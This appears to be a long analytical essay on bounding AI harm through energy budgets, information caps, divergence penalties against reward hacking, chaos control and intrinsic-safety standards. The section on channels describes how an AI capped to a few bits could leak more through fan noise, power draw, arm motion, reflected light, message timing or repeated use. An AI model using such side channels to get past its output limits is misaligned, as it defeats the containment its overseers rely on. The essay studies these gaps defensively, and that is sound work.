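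The proof shifts a small amount of probability onto extreme errors. Suppose that an error above t has probability 1/t³. A model that gives an answer with an error above a million once in 10,000 times, and otherwise answers as before, gains at least 100 in average reward, and the change uses less than 0.005 bits. If the tail were light, with errors above t having probability e⁻ᵗ, the same change would use about 144 bits, and the penalty would discourage it.

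Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true quality, relaxing the penalty makes the true quality grow without limit. They concede that independence probably fails in practice. They also tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of sampled texts, and the rewards looked mostly light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. A search for inputs with extreme rewards found little to exploit. A model that used the best such input one time in a hundred would need about 19 bits to raise its average reward by 0.026. These results are reassuring about the two reward models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs.

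Kwa and colleagues also considered accepting only outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold, which is the quantilizer's method. With heavy-tailed errors that are independent of quality, the true quality of the accepted outputs falls back to the original average as the threshold rises. A quantilizer therefore limits unmodelled harm but doesn't guarantee benefit.

Later work has mostly replaced the average with something closer to a hard cap. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an order α:

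D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) log₂ Σ Q(x) [P(x)/Q(x)]^α.

This measure becomes relative entropy as α approaches 1. As α grows without limit, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio, so a budget on it is a hard cap on that ratio. Raising α moves the budget gradually from the first kind of limit to the second. At α = 2, a 10-bit budget allows the one-in-a-billion event to happen at most about once in a thousand times. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any α above 1, a fixed budget keeps the average reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

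Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model on rewards raised to the sixth, eighth or tenth power to give them heavy tails, and judged the results with a stronger reward model. Under a relative-entropy penalty, the training reward generally kept rising as the model moved away from its starting point, while the stronger model's score rose at first and then collapsed. Penalties of higher order gave a steadier relation between the two. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that ordinary reward models have heavy tails. A finite average reward also doesn't limit a harm that the reward leaves out. Limiting that harm depends on how much probability the budget allows it.

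*Correlated Proxies* (2024) arrives at a similar remedy without assuming heavy tails. It compares how often the trained and the original policy visit each situation and take each action there, and penalises the chi-squared divergence between the two, which is the order-2 measure on another scale. Its theorem guarantees an improvement in the true reward if the proxy reward correlates with it under the original policy. The necessary penalty is proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation. An omitted variable makes r doubtful, because developers who have left a harm out of the true reward will probably overestimate the correlation. In all of the paper's test environments, the penalty did better than the usual one on action probabilities, and chi-squared often beat relative entropy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the theorem.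 *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) continues the older approach. It proves guarantees for relative-entropy penalties with light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails as an open problem.

### Influence and control, measured in bits

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed measuring an agent's influence by the channel capacity from its actions to the later states of its surroundings, and called the quantity empowerment. If each action always has the same effect, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can bring about. An arm that can put a vial in any of 64 slots has an empowerment of 6 bits.

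Calculating empowerment requires a model of which states follow which actions, so a calculation that ignores charge misses whatever the arm can do by charging its gripper. A hard cap on output bounds empowerment without such a model. Information can't increase along a chain of causes, so a planner that sends at most 10 bits has at most 10 bits of empowerment through those messages, including over states the engineers didn't model.

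A limit on empowerment alone is weaker, because channel capacity is an average. Suppose the thief's accomplice can send 30 bits, but the line loses the whole message two times out of three. The line's capacity is 10 bits per message, yet the thief gets the complete code a third of the time.

A limit on what a system can sense has a different effect. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measure control by how much it reduces entropy, which is uncertainty in bits. A system that could be in any of 1,024 equally likely states has 10 bits of entropy. They prove that

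ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

The left side is the reduction in uncertainty that a controller can achieve when it reacts to what it senses. The first term on the right is the most it could achieve without looking, and I(X;C) is the number of bits it has learned about the system's state. In one of their examples, a controller can either flip a two-state system or leave it alone. If both states are equally likely and the controller doesn't look, the uncertainty remains one bit whatever it chooses. If it looks, it learns one bit and can always leave the system in the state it wants.

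The first term, the entropy reduction possible without sensing, limits what the bound can guarantee about safety. An arm can sweep everything off a bench without looking, which makes it certain that every vial is on the floor. Cutting off an AI system's sensors therefore limits how precisely it can act but doesn't prevent crude damage. According to *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, the first term must be the largest reduction available from any starting distribution, not just the actual one, which loosens the bound further. Entropy also doesn't distinguish good states from bad ones, so certain ruin and certain success both have zero entropy. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) credits Delvenne and Sandberg with an extension to general convex costs, which may come closer to measuring harm. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback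 Controlled Systems* (2012) reports analogous results for physical entropy when the controller acts repeatedly.

Touchette and Lloyd also apply their theorem to chaotic systems, in which small differences grow at every step. If every available action spreads the possible states apart by a factor of at least 2^λ per step, the controller has to take in at least λ bits per step just to keep the uncertainty from growing. For linear systems this leads to the data-rate theorem, which Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, and separately Girish Nair and Robin Evans, published in 2004. If small deviations in each independent direction grow by a factor λᵢ per step, a controller can stabilise the system only if it receives at least

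Σ log₂|λᵢ|

bits per step, where the sum runs over the directions in which |λᵢ| is 1 or more.

The reason is easiest to see in one dimension. Suppose the controller knows that the state lies in an interval of length L. After one step the interval has length λL. From a message of r bits, the controller can learn which of 2ʳ equal parts contains the state, leaving an interval of length λL/2ʳ. This length is at most L only if r is at least log₂ λ.

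The theorem sets a minimum information rate for a task, however clever the controller is. When a one-metre pole with a weight at the top falls, a small tilt grows about 23-fold in a second, so balancing the pole takes at least 4.5 bits a second. This information has to pass through every link of the control loop, so a planner that balances the pole itself has to send at least that much to the motors. That adds up to about 16,000 bits in an hour, at which point the counting bound allows any event to become 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ times as probable and so excludes nothing.

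Engineers can avoid this by having a simple fixed controller near the motors handle the balancing and letting the planner choose only which routine to run. Choosing among 1,024 routines takes 10 bits, however many bits flow inside the fixed controller, provided that the planner can't influence that controller in any other way. The engineers can then test every routine, but the planner can no longer invent movements that aren't on the list.

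A program that monitors an AI agent also needs a minimum amount of information. *AI Harness* (Zhong and Zhu, 2026) considers a monitor that sees each action an agent proposes, reads some sensors, and decides what to allow. Suppose the agent proposes to resume heating a reactor, and the reactor may have any of eight faults, each with a single safe response that is wrong for the other seven. A monitor without memory needs sensor readings that distinguish all eight faults, which takes 3 bits. In general, Zhong and Zhu draw each situation as a point and join two points if no response is safe in both. The monitor needs at least as many different readings as the fewest colours that can be assigned to the points so that no two joined points share a colour.

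A similar bound holds for noisy sensors. With 1,024 equally likely situations, each with its own safe responses that are unsafe in the others, a monitor that errs at most one time in a hundred needs at least about 9.8 bits from its sensors. Meeting these bounds is necessary but not sufficient. If responses A and B are safe in one situation, B and C in another, and A and C in a third, every pair of situations shares a safe response, so no points are joined, but no single response is safe in all three. If the model omits a variable, the true requirement is usually higher, because the variable adds situations that the monitor has to tell apart.

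Zhong and Zhu tested what happens when the monitor gets too little information. They ran a language-model agent through 450 tasks under each of four conditions, and in 428 of the 450 the agent's proposals stayed within the set that the theory assumes. With full information, the monitor completed and verified all 428. Without the sensor readings, it completed none, but it broke no safety rule because it held still.

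### Which channels the cap counts

The counting bound covers all the effects of messages sent through the capped channel, but not the effects of messages sent any other way. Engineers might limit a laboratory AI to a 10-bit display and forget that someone can hear the cooling fan, measure the power draw or watch the arm. A six-jointed arm that receives a 16-bit command for each joint a thousand times a second takes in 96,000 bits a second, and many of these bits are visible in how it moves. An AI that can vary the fan noise, the power draw or the arm's motion has another channel, and engineers can miss channels just as they can miss hazards.

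Physics offers a way to bound all channels at once. Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of a channel with thermal noise is

C = B log₂(1 + P/(kTB)),

where P is the power that reaches the receiver, B is the bandwidth in hertz, T is the temperature of the noise and k is Boltzmann's constant. Widening the band increases C, but never beyond P/(kT ln 2). Each bit therefore takes at least kT ln 2 joules at the receiver, the same amount as in Landauer's principle. A cap on the total power that leaves a machine, in whatever form, caps the bits it can send through any channel, known or unknown.

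The cap that an energy limit puts on information is far too high to be useful. At room temperature, one microwatt allows about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ bits per second. To keep a machine to 10 bits, engineers would have to limit the energy that reaches any receiver to about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, less than a tenth of the energy of one photon of visible light. Lifting a vial takes 0.15 joules, enough for 5 × 10¹⁹ bits. At 3 kelvin, a receiver needs only about a hundredth as much energy per bit, so the cap is even higher.

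The limit can also fail altogether, because the energy that carries a signal needn't come from the machine. If a machine tilts a small flap in a sunlit window, a camera outside can read the reflections. The machine supplies only the energy to move the flap, but each square centimetre of flap reflects up to about a tenth of a watt of sunlight, 100,000 times the microwatt in the example. To restore the bound, engineers would have to count the light that enters the room as well as the machine's own power, or close the blinds, which again requires them to know about the window.

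Timing adds bits even on a known channel. If a system may send its 10-bit message at any of the 86,400 seconds in a day, it has about 88 million choices, or 26.4 bits. The bound for the vault is then almost 9 per cent, instead of the one in a million the engineers expected. They can remove most of the extra bits by storing the message and releasing it at a fixed time, but if the system may also stay silent, silence counts as one extra message.

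Bits add up over repeated use. A system that sends 10 bits a day sends 30 in three days, and three copies of it that share a purpose and have all read the code can send 30 in one day. The same problem affects low-bandwidth oracles, which may give only short answers, whenever people ask more than one question. Quantilizers have the same weakness. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends them to sequences of decisions by assuming, roughly, that each decision adds its own harm independently of the others. That assumption fails for the vault, where only the complete code does harm. Thirty decisions with q = ½ can make a particular sequence about a billion times as probable as it would otherwise be. Engineers can instead apply a single limit to the whole sequence, but a total of 10 bits over a thousand decisions leaves an average of a hundredth of a bit for each.

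## How a small input can release a large effect

An energy budget rules out harms that require the planner to use a lot of energy, and a bit cap rules out harms that require it to use a lot of information. The main objection to relying on physical limits is that some harms require very little of either, because the planner only has to trigger them and something else in the world supplies the remaining energy and information.

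### One bit of influence

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes an agent that can either press a button that cuts the electricity to a million houses or leave it alone. With two actions, its empowerment (the channel capacity from its actions to its surroundings) is at most one bit. Pressing the button takes a few thousandths of a joule, but if each house draws a kilowatt, it cuts off a gigawatt.

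Amodei and colleagues also describe the converse case, in which someone in the room writes down everything the agent does. The agent's empowerment is then as large as it can be, even if nothing else changes. An arm with 1,024 harmless gestures would have 10 bits of empowerment, ten times as much as the agent with the button, but its only effect would be the written record. Amodei and colleagues conclude that empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls its surroundings more than how much it affects them.

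"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considers penalising an agent for its empowerment, a measure of how much it could influence its environment. The aim is to discourage a cleaning robot, for example, from carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it never meant to use the water there. The paper suggests that variants of the idea deserve more work, but notes that the simple version rewards some bad behaviour. An agent could lower its empowerment by smashing a vase, because it could then no longer choose to smash it later.

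A hard cap on bits cannot exclude the button, because H is one bit and any planner with a choice to make needs at least one bit.

### Mayer's spark and Maxwell's singular points

Physicists met the same problem soon after they had formulated the conservation of energy. One of the first statements of that law is an 1842 paper by the German physician Robert Mayer, who based it on the principle *causa aequat effectum* (cause equals effect) and held that nothing in a chain of causes and effects can shrink to zero. When a spark blows up a powder store, energy is conserved because the energy of the explosion was already in the powder, although the small spark seems to contradict Mayer's principle. Mayer was already discussing sparks and explosions in a letter of 1844, according to Bordoni's *Unexpected Convergence between Science and Philosophy* (2014). His short 1876 essay *Über Auslösung* (On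 Triggering) argued that a trigger generally has no quantitative relation to what it releases.

James Clerk Maxwell reached a similar view from a debate about free will. In an 1861 lecture, Hermann von Helmholtz had argued from the conservation of energy that no vital force can act in a living body independently of physical conditions. Probably in reaction, Maxwell wrote in an 1862 letter that the gunpowder, not the man who pulls the trigger, propels the bullet. In an 1873 essay he used the term "singular points" for conditions in which a tiny influence decides between very different outcomes. His examples include a rock balanced on a mountainside, a spark that sets fire to a forest, a spore that blights potatoes and a word that starts a war. He wrote that the work needed to set off such a system bears no definite proportion to the energy it then releases.

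The French engineer Adhémar Barré de Saint-Venant went further in 1877. In Bordoni's account, he used the example of a spark that makes a powder store blow up a fortress, and held that the ratio of the triggering work to the energy released can be so small that it becomes zero. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand replied to this school in 1878 that a body in perfectly unstable balance needs only an infinitely small force to start moving, and that in a real body some small force always determines the outcome. Saint-Venant's school wanted to show that the conservation of energy did not rule out a mind acting on matter. If they were right about triggers, it also does not rule out a machine doing great damage with a small energy budget.

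### The energy balance with the surroundings included

The energy balance for the robot can be extended to the room around it. Let W be the energy the arm delivers to the room, and let E be the energy that reaches the person or object at risk. Let A be the available storage of the room, the most energy that anything could extract from its contents as they stand at the start. The room can't give out more than it held plus what it received, so

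E ≤ W + A.

Any mains electricity, piped gas or sunlight that enters the room during the task adds a third term.

An energy budget B limits W but not A. To rule out a harm that takes H joules, the engineers therefore need B + A to be less than H, which is much harder than keeping B below H. In the earlier example, the centrifuge took 20 joules to topple and the arm had a budget of 10. A 2-kilogram bottle on a shelf one metre above the bench holds another 19.6 joules, so if the arm nudges the bottle off the shelf, the engineers can no longer conclude from the budget that the centrifuge will stay upright.

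W and A also differ in how engineers can determine them. A meter on the power supply measures the energy going into the arm, so a limit on W holds even if the model omits the bottle. To work out A, engineers have to add up the energy available from everything in the room, and the total will be too small if they miss an item. They could err on the safe side by counting everything that can burn, but a 30-kilogram wooden bench alone adds nearly 500 million joules, so the bound would be sound but would exclude almost nothing.

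A tighter bound accounts for some energy stores being harder to set off than others. Let A(W) be the most energy that inputs totalling W can release. Then E ≤ W + A(W), and A(W) can be small even in a room full of fuel, provided that every large store takes more than W to set off. A wooden bench needs a sustained flame, so a budget of 10 joules would not ignite it. However, A(W) has to include chains, in which one store sets off the next. If burning solvent can ignite the bench, the bench's energy counts as releasable as soon as someone puts the solvent on it.

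### A litre of ethanol

Suppose a laboratory arm is limited to 100 watts, so it can deliver at most 0.36 megajoules (MJ) in an hour. A litre of ethanol on the same bench releases about 21 MJ when it burns, 58 times as much. At room temperature the air just above an open container holds enough vapour to catch fire, and the most easily ignited mixture of vapour and air needs less than a thousandth of a joule. The energy released can therefore be more than 20 billion times the energy that started the fire.

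As with the charged gripper, a lower energy budget doesn't help. At 100 watts, the arm delivers enough energy in an hour for 360 million such ignitions. Normally only a tiny share of that energy becomes sparks, but the energy budget doesn't limit that share. Manufacturers of equipment for explosive atmospheres therefore keep the energy in particular circuits below what ignition requires.

The inequality covers the fire because A includes the 21 MJ, but it does not cover the button. Pressing the button cuts power to a million houses, which releases no energy. The harm comes from stopping the flow of electricity to refrigerators, heating and medical equipment, so it would not appear even in an account of every joule in the city.

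### Steering a chaotic system

In a chaotic system small differences grow of their own accord, so no particular store has to go off. The usual example is a model that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963, a drastic simplification of a layer of fluid heated from below:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The state circles for a while where x is positive, crosses to where x is negative, and later crosses back. Plotted in three dimensions, its path looks like the two wings of a butterfly. The distance between two nearby states grows on average by a factor of e^0.906, about 2.5, in each unit of time. The number 0.906 is the system's largest Lyapunov exponent, the standard measure of this growth. After about 15 time units, a small disturbance has grown a millionfold.

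The same growth rate lets small inputs steer the system. By the data-rate theorem, a controller needs at least 0.906/ln 2, or about 1.3, bits per time unit to keep the state near a chosen path. The theorem applies to linear systems, so this figure is an estimate of the minimum for Lorenz's model.

*Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor* (Miyoshi and Sun, 2022) tested how small a controller's pushes could be and still keep Lorenz's model in one wing of the attractor. One run of the model served as the true system. Every 8 steps of 0.01 time units, the controller received measurements of x, y and z with random errors of typically 1.4, and combined them with its own forecasts, which left an error of about 0.32. It then ran three forecasts from slightly different starting points. If any of them crossed to the other wing, the controller pushed the true system slightly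 at each of the next seven steps, in a direction calculated from the difference between a forecast that crossed and one that did not.

When forecasts covered four circuits of a wing (about three time units), pushes of size 0.05 kept the system in its wing for all 8,000 steps in 39 of 40 runs. A push of this size is about 3.5 per cent of the typical measurement error and less than a tenth of the distance the state moves in one step. Smaller pushes of 0.02 succeeded in only 2 of 40 runs, and larger pushes of 0.5 succeeded in only 21. Control nearly always failed when the forecasts were shorter than about two and a half circuits, and pushes in random directions were ineffective.

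The result about random pushes limits how much chaos strengthens the objection. A laboratory arm stirs the air whenever it moves, and in a chaotic atmosphere that will change the weather somewhere weeks later, as will the movement of any passing bird. But there is no reason to think that an unplanned disturbance makes a storm more likely. Chaos becomes a hazard when a planner can forecast well enough to choose disturbances for their later effects.

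Later studies have extended the method. *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (Sun, Miyoshi and Richard, 2023) used a larger model and avoided extreme events with small pushes designed in advance, although the controller had only partial and imperfect measurements. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) repeated the butterfly task but calculated the pushes differently. Its method treats the desired future as a measurement and estimates the present state that would best fit it. Unlike the 2022 method in the same tests, it worked without artificially widening the spread of the forecasts.

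An older approach deals with disturbances that the controller can't predict. *Partial control of chaos* (2018) looks for a "safe set", a group of states from which a small correction can always return the system to the group, whatever the next disturbance does. In the Lorenz system, corrections of at most 0.055 were enough to withstand disturbances as large as 0.080, so a controller can be weaker than the disturbances it works against. The 0.055 limit was about the smallest for which a safe set existed.

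The test closest to real weather used a simulated tropical cyclone. In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) ran a regional weather model with a 5-kilometre grid over an area of 2,000 by 2,000 kilometres. They simulated 101 storms with slightly different initial moisture, chose one at random to stand in for the real storm, and gave the controller the other 100 for its forecasts. Once an hour for 72 hours, the controller could remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air within 500 kilometres of the storm's centre. A weaker storm has a higher central pressure, so the target was to raise it from about 955 hectopascals to 960.

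Sawada and colleagues tried six settings, from drying nearly the whole area to drying only the few places with the strongest expected effect. All but the most restrictive weakened the storm. The useful places lay about 250 kilometres from the storm's centre, and the area treated at any one time could be under 1,000 square kilometres. An earlier study of artificial ocean cooling had estimated the necessary area at around 100,000 square kilometres.

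The intervention is small only compared with a cyclone. Removing half a gram of water from each kilogram of air, over 1,000 square kilometres and a depth of 500 metres, means condensing about 290,000 tonnes of water. That releases about 7 × 10¹⁴ joules of heat. Spread over an hour, this is 200 gigawatts, or about 6 per cent of the world's average electricity output. An energy budget for any ordinary machine would be far too small to allow this method. It would not necessarily exclude spreading a thin chemical film on the sea, which Sawada and colleagues mention because such films can reportedly cut evaporation by up to half in ideal conditions. The film would work by blocking a natural flow of energy, much as the button does.

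Sawada and colleagues did not claim that anyone could do this to a real storm, and they left the success rate over many storms to later work. In both the cyclone experiment and Miyoshi and Sun's butterfly experiment, the controller also forecast with the same model that generated "nature", so its measurements were imperfect but its model omitted no variables. *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems* (2026) continues the work on environmental systems with many variables, where a perfect model is least likely.

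### Limiting what the surroundings can release

One reply to the objection is to reduce A directly. Engineers can measure the fuel, gas cylinders and raised loads in a room, and remove whatever the task doesn't need. Replacing the litre of ethanol with 10 millilitres cuts its contribution from 21 MJ to 0.21 MJ. Getting below the 10-joule scale of the centrifuge example would mean keeping less than half a thousandth of a millilitre. A laboratory that uses solvents can't meet that limit, but it can keep any fire small enough to burn out on a steel tray.

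The air supply also sets a rough limit on the energy of a fire, and this limit does not depend on a list of fuels. Nearly all organic fuels release about the same energy for each kilogram of oxygen they consume, roughly 13 MJ. A cubic metre of air can therefore support a fire of about 3.6 MJ, whether the fuel is ethanol, paper or an unlisted plastic. A sealed box that holds half a cubic metre of air allows at most about 1.8 MJ. If the engineers fill the box with nitrogen, the ethanol can't burn. The limit does not apply to explosives, which contain their own oxygen, and some metals release more energy per kilogram of oxygen than organic fuels do.

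This reply covers the fire from the first section better than anything so far. The engineers there forgot about static charge, but in a nitrogen-filled box the spark would be harmless. They need to know that the solvent burns, which is printed on the bottle, but not every way an arm could ignite it. The omitted variables that matter are then unlisted stores of energy, which seem easier to find than unlisted triggers because they have to be physically in the room.

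The reply does not cover harms that involve no release of energy. An arm that opens a valve on a cylinder of toxic gas or spills a culture of Maxwell's potato blight does damage that has little to do with energy. Engineers would need separate limits on toxic and infectious material, each with its own list. Preventing the blackout would require another kind of limit, on which switches the machine can reach.

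It also matters who applies the limit. If the engineers clear the room before the arm starts, the planner plays no part in applying the limit. If they instead penalize the planner for the releasable energy within its reach, they recreate the problem with the vase, because the planner could lower the penalty by burning the ethanol.

### Limiting energy and bits together

Another reply is that a harm has to get past every limit, so engineers can apply an energy budget and a bit cap at once. The examples so far need very different amounts of each:

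| Harm | Energy the machine has to supply | Information it has to send |
|---|---|---|
| Toppling the centrifuge | about 20 joules | almost none |
| Giving a thief the nine-digit vault code | negligible | about 30 bits |
| Weakening the simulated cyclone by drying the air | up to about 7 × 10¹⁴ joules an hour | not measured |
| Igniting the ethanol | under a thousandth of a joule | almost none |
| Cutting power to a million houses | a few thousandths of a joule | one bit |

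A budget of 10 joules rules out the centrifuge and the cyclone, as long as no other energy store contributes. A cap of 10 bits makes the vault very unlikely to open. The cap also limits the steering of chaotic systems. At 1.3 bits per time unit, keeping the Lorenz system near a chosen path for 80 time units, the length of Miyoshi and Sun's runs, takes at least 105 bits. Keeping it anywhere within one wing is less demanding and may take fewer. Both limits allow the fire and the blackout, and no setting of the two that leaves the planner any choice would prevent them.

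Limiting both energy and information is more useful if engineers also test the jobs the planner can choose. Suppose a 10-bit cap applies to the whole job of carrying sixty vials, so that the planner can choose among 1,024 complete jobs, each fixed in advance. At ten minutes a job, the engineers can run all of them in about a week. If they test with 10 millilitres of real solvent on the bench, a spark on the fortieth trip would cause a small fire and reveal a hazard that nobody had modelled. The energy budget limits the direct damage from a bad run. The test would reveal the hazard only if conditions that day resemble those in later use. Static charge builds up much more in dry air, so a test in a humid summer might miss it.

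The cap has to apply to the whole job. If the planner can choose any of 1,024 routines for each of the sixty trips, there are 2⁶⁰⁰ possible sequences, and testing each routine once would not reveal a charge that takes forty trips to accumulate.

### Whether a dangerous plan needs a predictable world

Chaos is also an objection to guaranteed safety in general, since a chaotic world may be impossible to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues answered that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would be evidence that accurate world models are possible.

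The control experiments support part of this argument. Miyoshi and Sun's controller failed when its forecasts were too short, and random pushes did not help, so deliberate steering did require prediction. Surprisingly short forecasts were enough, however, because the controller started again from new measurements every 8 steps. An initial error grows about 15-fold over a forecast of three time units, which leaves the forecast usable. If a verifier tried to predict the whole run of 80 time units from its starting point, the error would grow by a factor of about 10³¹. Reliable control over a long period therefore doesn't imply that anyone could have forecast the path.

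A verifier can avoid the long forecast by checking the controller's rule for responding instead of predicting each movement. The safe sets in *Partial control of chaos* allow this kind of check. Once someone has found such a set, checking one step at a time is enough to prove that the system stays inside it, for any disturbance up to the assumed size. Dalrymple and colleagues' reply therefore seems sound for harms that depend on sustained, deliberate steering, provided the effects of whatever the model omits stay within that size.

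Dalrymple and colleagues' argument that reliability is evidence of a predictable world does not cover the ethanol fire. The laboratory planner never steered toward a fire, and almost any spark at almost any moment would have ignited the vapour. The planner was reliable at moving vials, which is no evidence that anyone has modelled the gripper's charge.

They also argue more generally that every strategy for safe AI relies on some beliefs about the world, and that if no model can be accurate enough to guarantee a specification, then presumably nothing else can either. The nitrogen-filled box is a partial exception, because it prevents the fire without an accurate model of how the arm behaves or what charge it carries. It still relies on the belief that there is almost no oxygen inside, which an oxygen meter can check while the arm is working.

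## Certified equipment that relies on an energy limit

Regulators already approve two kinds of machine on the basis of an energy limit: electrical devices for places where the air may be explosive, and small drones that fly over people. The electrical devices are closer to the proposal because their certification covers the hazard that the laboratory's energy budget could not guard against, a vapour that ignites from less than a thousandth of a joule.

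### From a mine bell to a standard

On 14 October 1913 an explosion at the Universal Colliery in Senghenydd, South Wales, killed 439 men and boys, and a rescuer died the next day. It was the worst in British mining history, according to *Universal. Senghenydd, Glamorganshire*, an account by the mining-history society NMRS. Nobody established the cause for certain, but the inquiry suspected that a spark from the signalling bells had lit firedamp, the methane that seeps from coal. According to CEP Magazine, the gas explosion threw up coal dust, which exploded and threw up more. The bells ran on a few battery cells, and experts disagreed about whether so weak a battery could have started the explosion.

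R. V. Wheeler, chief chemist to the government's Explosions in Mines Committee, tested bell circuits in mixtures of methane and air. He concluded that below 25 volts there would be little risk if resistors kept the current under about 0.3 amperes (quoted in Watts, 1914, *Investigations into a System of Electric Bell Signalling for Use in Collieries*). He also preferred Leclanché cells to dry batteries because their high internal resistance limits the current by itself.

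This became the method called intrinsic safety. Hutcheon's *Intrinsic Safety Rules OK for Process Instrumentation (Part 1)* (1982) dates the first certificate for above-ground use to 1936 and the first formal standard to 1945, and says the technique became established only in the 1960s. The current international standard, *Explosive atmospheres* (2023) from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines intrinsic safety as restricting the electrical energy in exposed equipment and wiring to a level too low to ignite the surrounding atmosphere through sparks or heat. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Explosive Atmospheres* (2024) reprints the text unchanged. IEC added two more interpretation sheets in September 2025, and a notice from the testing company Intertek lists the changes for a joint US and Canadian version, revised in January 2026.

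### How engineers measure the threshold

The standard sorts explosive gases into groups and gives each group an ignition energy. For hydrogen it is 40 microjoules (millionths of a joule), about the energy needed to lift a grain of sand by a metre. The table also gives the largest current that a 28-volt supply may deliver into a short circuit, with a safety factor of 1.5. The last column gives the maximum power, which follows from that current. A supply behind a fixed resistor delivers the most power when the load takes half the voltage and half the short-circuit current, so the maximum is a quarter of the full voltage times the short-circuit current.

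| Group and test gas | Ignition energy | Current allowed at 28 volts | Most power available |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, mines (methane) | 525 microjoules | 515 milliamperes | 3.6 watts |
| IIA (propane) | 320 microjoules | 396 milliamperes | 2.8 watts |
| IIB (ethylene) | 160 microjoules | 299 milliamperes | 2.1 watts |
| IIC (hydrogen) | 40 microjoules | 120 milliamperes | 0.84 watts |

The limits come from experiments with the spark test apparatus. Four thin tungsten wires turn at about 80 revolutions a minute and scrape across a slotted cadmium disc, repeatedly closing and opening the circuit under test. The chamber around them holds the gas at a concentration that ignites easily, such as 21 per cent hydrogen in air. A direct-current circuit passes if the gas doesn't ignite in 400 revolutions, half of them with the current reversed. Before and after each series, the testers check that the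 apparatus ignites the gas with a reference circuit, and they discard the result if the second check fails.

Each test makes about 1,600 sparks. If none of them ignites the gas, the testers can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about one spark in 530 would, so the safety factor matters a great deal. Engineers multiply the current in circuits with a coil, or the voltage in circuits with a capacitor, by 1.5 before comparing it with the limit. Because the stored energy is proportional to the square of the current or voltage, this cuts the permitted energy by a factor of 2.25.

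Cawley (1986), in *A Statistical Determination of Spark Ignition Safety Factors*, a report for the US Bureau of Mines, measured how much safety depends on the safety factor. He ran 100 tests for each data point, raising the current after each test without an ignition and lowering it after each test with one. For circuits with resistors or coils, the published limit curves lay near the average ignition current, at which about half the tests ended in an ignition. Some ignitions happened well below the curves. The standard acknowledges that a circuit within its tables might still ignite gas in the apparatus. The limit is therefore a sound bound only statistically, and only with the safety factor included.

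Other sources give lower ignition energies than the standard. About Mechanics' *What Is Minimum Ignition Energy*, a popular reference page, lists about 300 microjoules for methane, 80 for ethylene and 17 for hydrogen. Dividing the standard's values by 2.25 for the safety factor gives 233, 71 and 18, so a coil is allowed to store roughly the least energy known to ignite each gas, or somewhat less. Real circuits seem to have more margin because their sparks use energy inefficiently. In Cawley's tests with capacitors, no spark ignited methane when the stored energy was below 4,100 microjoules, about 14 times the popular figure.

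The energy needed also varied with the circuit. On average, igniting methane took 7 thousandths of a joule from a 10-microfarad capacitor and 111 thousandths from a 1,330-microfarad one, which released its energy over about 500 microseconds instead of 3.5. H is therefore not a fixed number of joules, even for one gas. The standard sets separate limits on voltage, current, capacitance and inductance (a coil's ability to store energy when current flows), so engineers don't have to rely on a single energy figure.

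### One circuit, worked through

The standard includes a worked example of a circuit for use in hydrogen. A battery of at most 23.5 volts feeds a 300-ohm resistor, followed by a coil with a resistance of 1,100 ohms and an inductance of 100 millihenries. The coil might be part of a valve or a relay.

If the wires touch before the coil, the current is 23.5/300, or 78 milliamperes. Multiplied by 1.5, this is 118 milliamperes, and the limit for hydrogen in the table at this voltage is 275, so this is safe. In normal use the current also passes through the coil and is 23.5/1,400, or 16.8 milliamperes. Multiplied by 1.5, this is 25.2 milliamperes, which is also safe, but the margin is much smaller because the limit for a 100-millihenry coil is 28.3. At that limit the coil stores ½LI² = ½ × 0.1 × 0.0283², or 40 microjoules, which agrees with the ignition energy.

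The 1,100 ohms must be the coil's lowest resistance in use. Suppose the engineers measured it at 20 °C and someone installs the coil in a plant at −40 °C. Copper conducts better when cold, so the resistance falls to about 840 ohms. With the safety factor applied, the current rises to 30.9 milliamperes and the circuit fails. The calculation left out temperature, although here the safety factor would probably have absorbed the error.

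The energy limit also depends on the 300-ohm resistor, which gives off 1.8 watts of heat in a short circuit. Under the standard's usual rule, such a part may carry no more than two-thirds of its rating, so the engineers would choose a resistor rated for at least 2.8 watts.

Engineers then assume that any part that doesn't meet the construction rules has already failed, in whatever combination is worst. Parts that do meet the rules can still fail, and the standard calls these failures countable faults. Equipment at the strictest level, "ia", must pass with any one countable fault when the 1.5 factor is applied, and with any two when it isn't. Level "ib" equipment must pass with any one countable fault and the factor applied, while level "ic" equipment is assessed with no countable faults and no factor. If one fault causes others, they count together as one.

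### Any controller, but not any connection

Most plants keep their computers and power supplies in a safe area and run cables into the hazardous one. Engineers can put a diode safety barrier where the cable leaves the safe area. Its diodes limit the voltage, a resistor after them limits the current, and a fuse protects the diodes if the voltage on the safe side rises too far. Engineers assess the barrier for any safe-side voltage up to a stated maximum, often the mains voltage.

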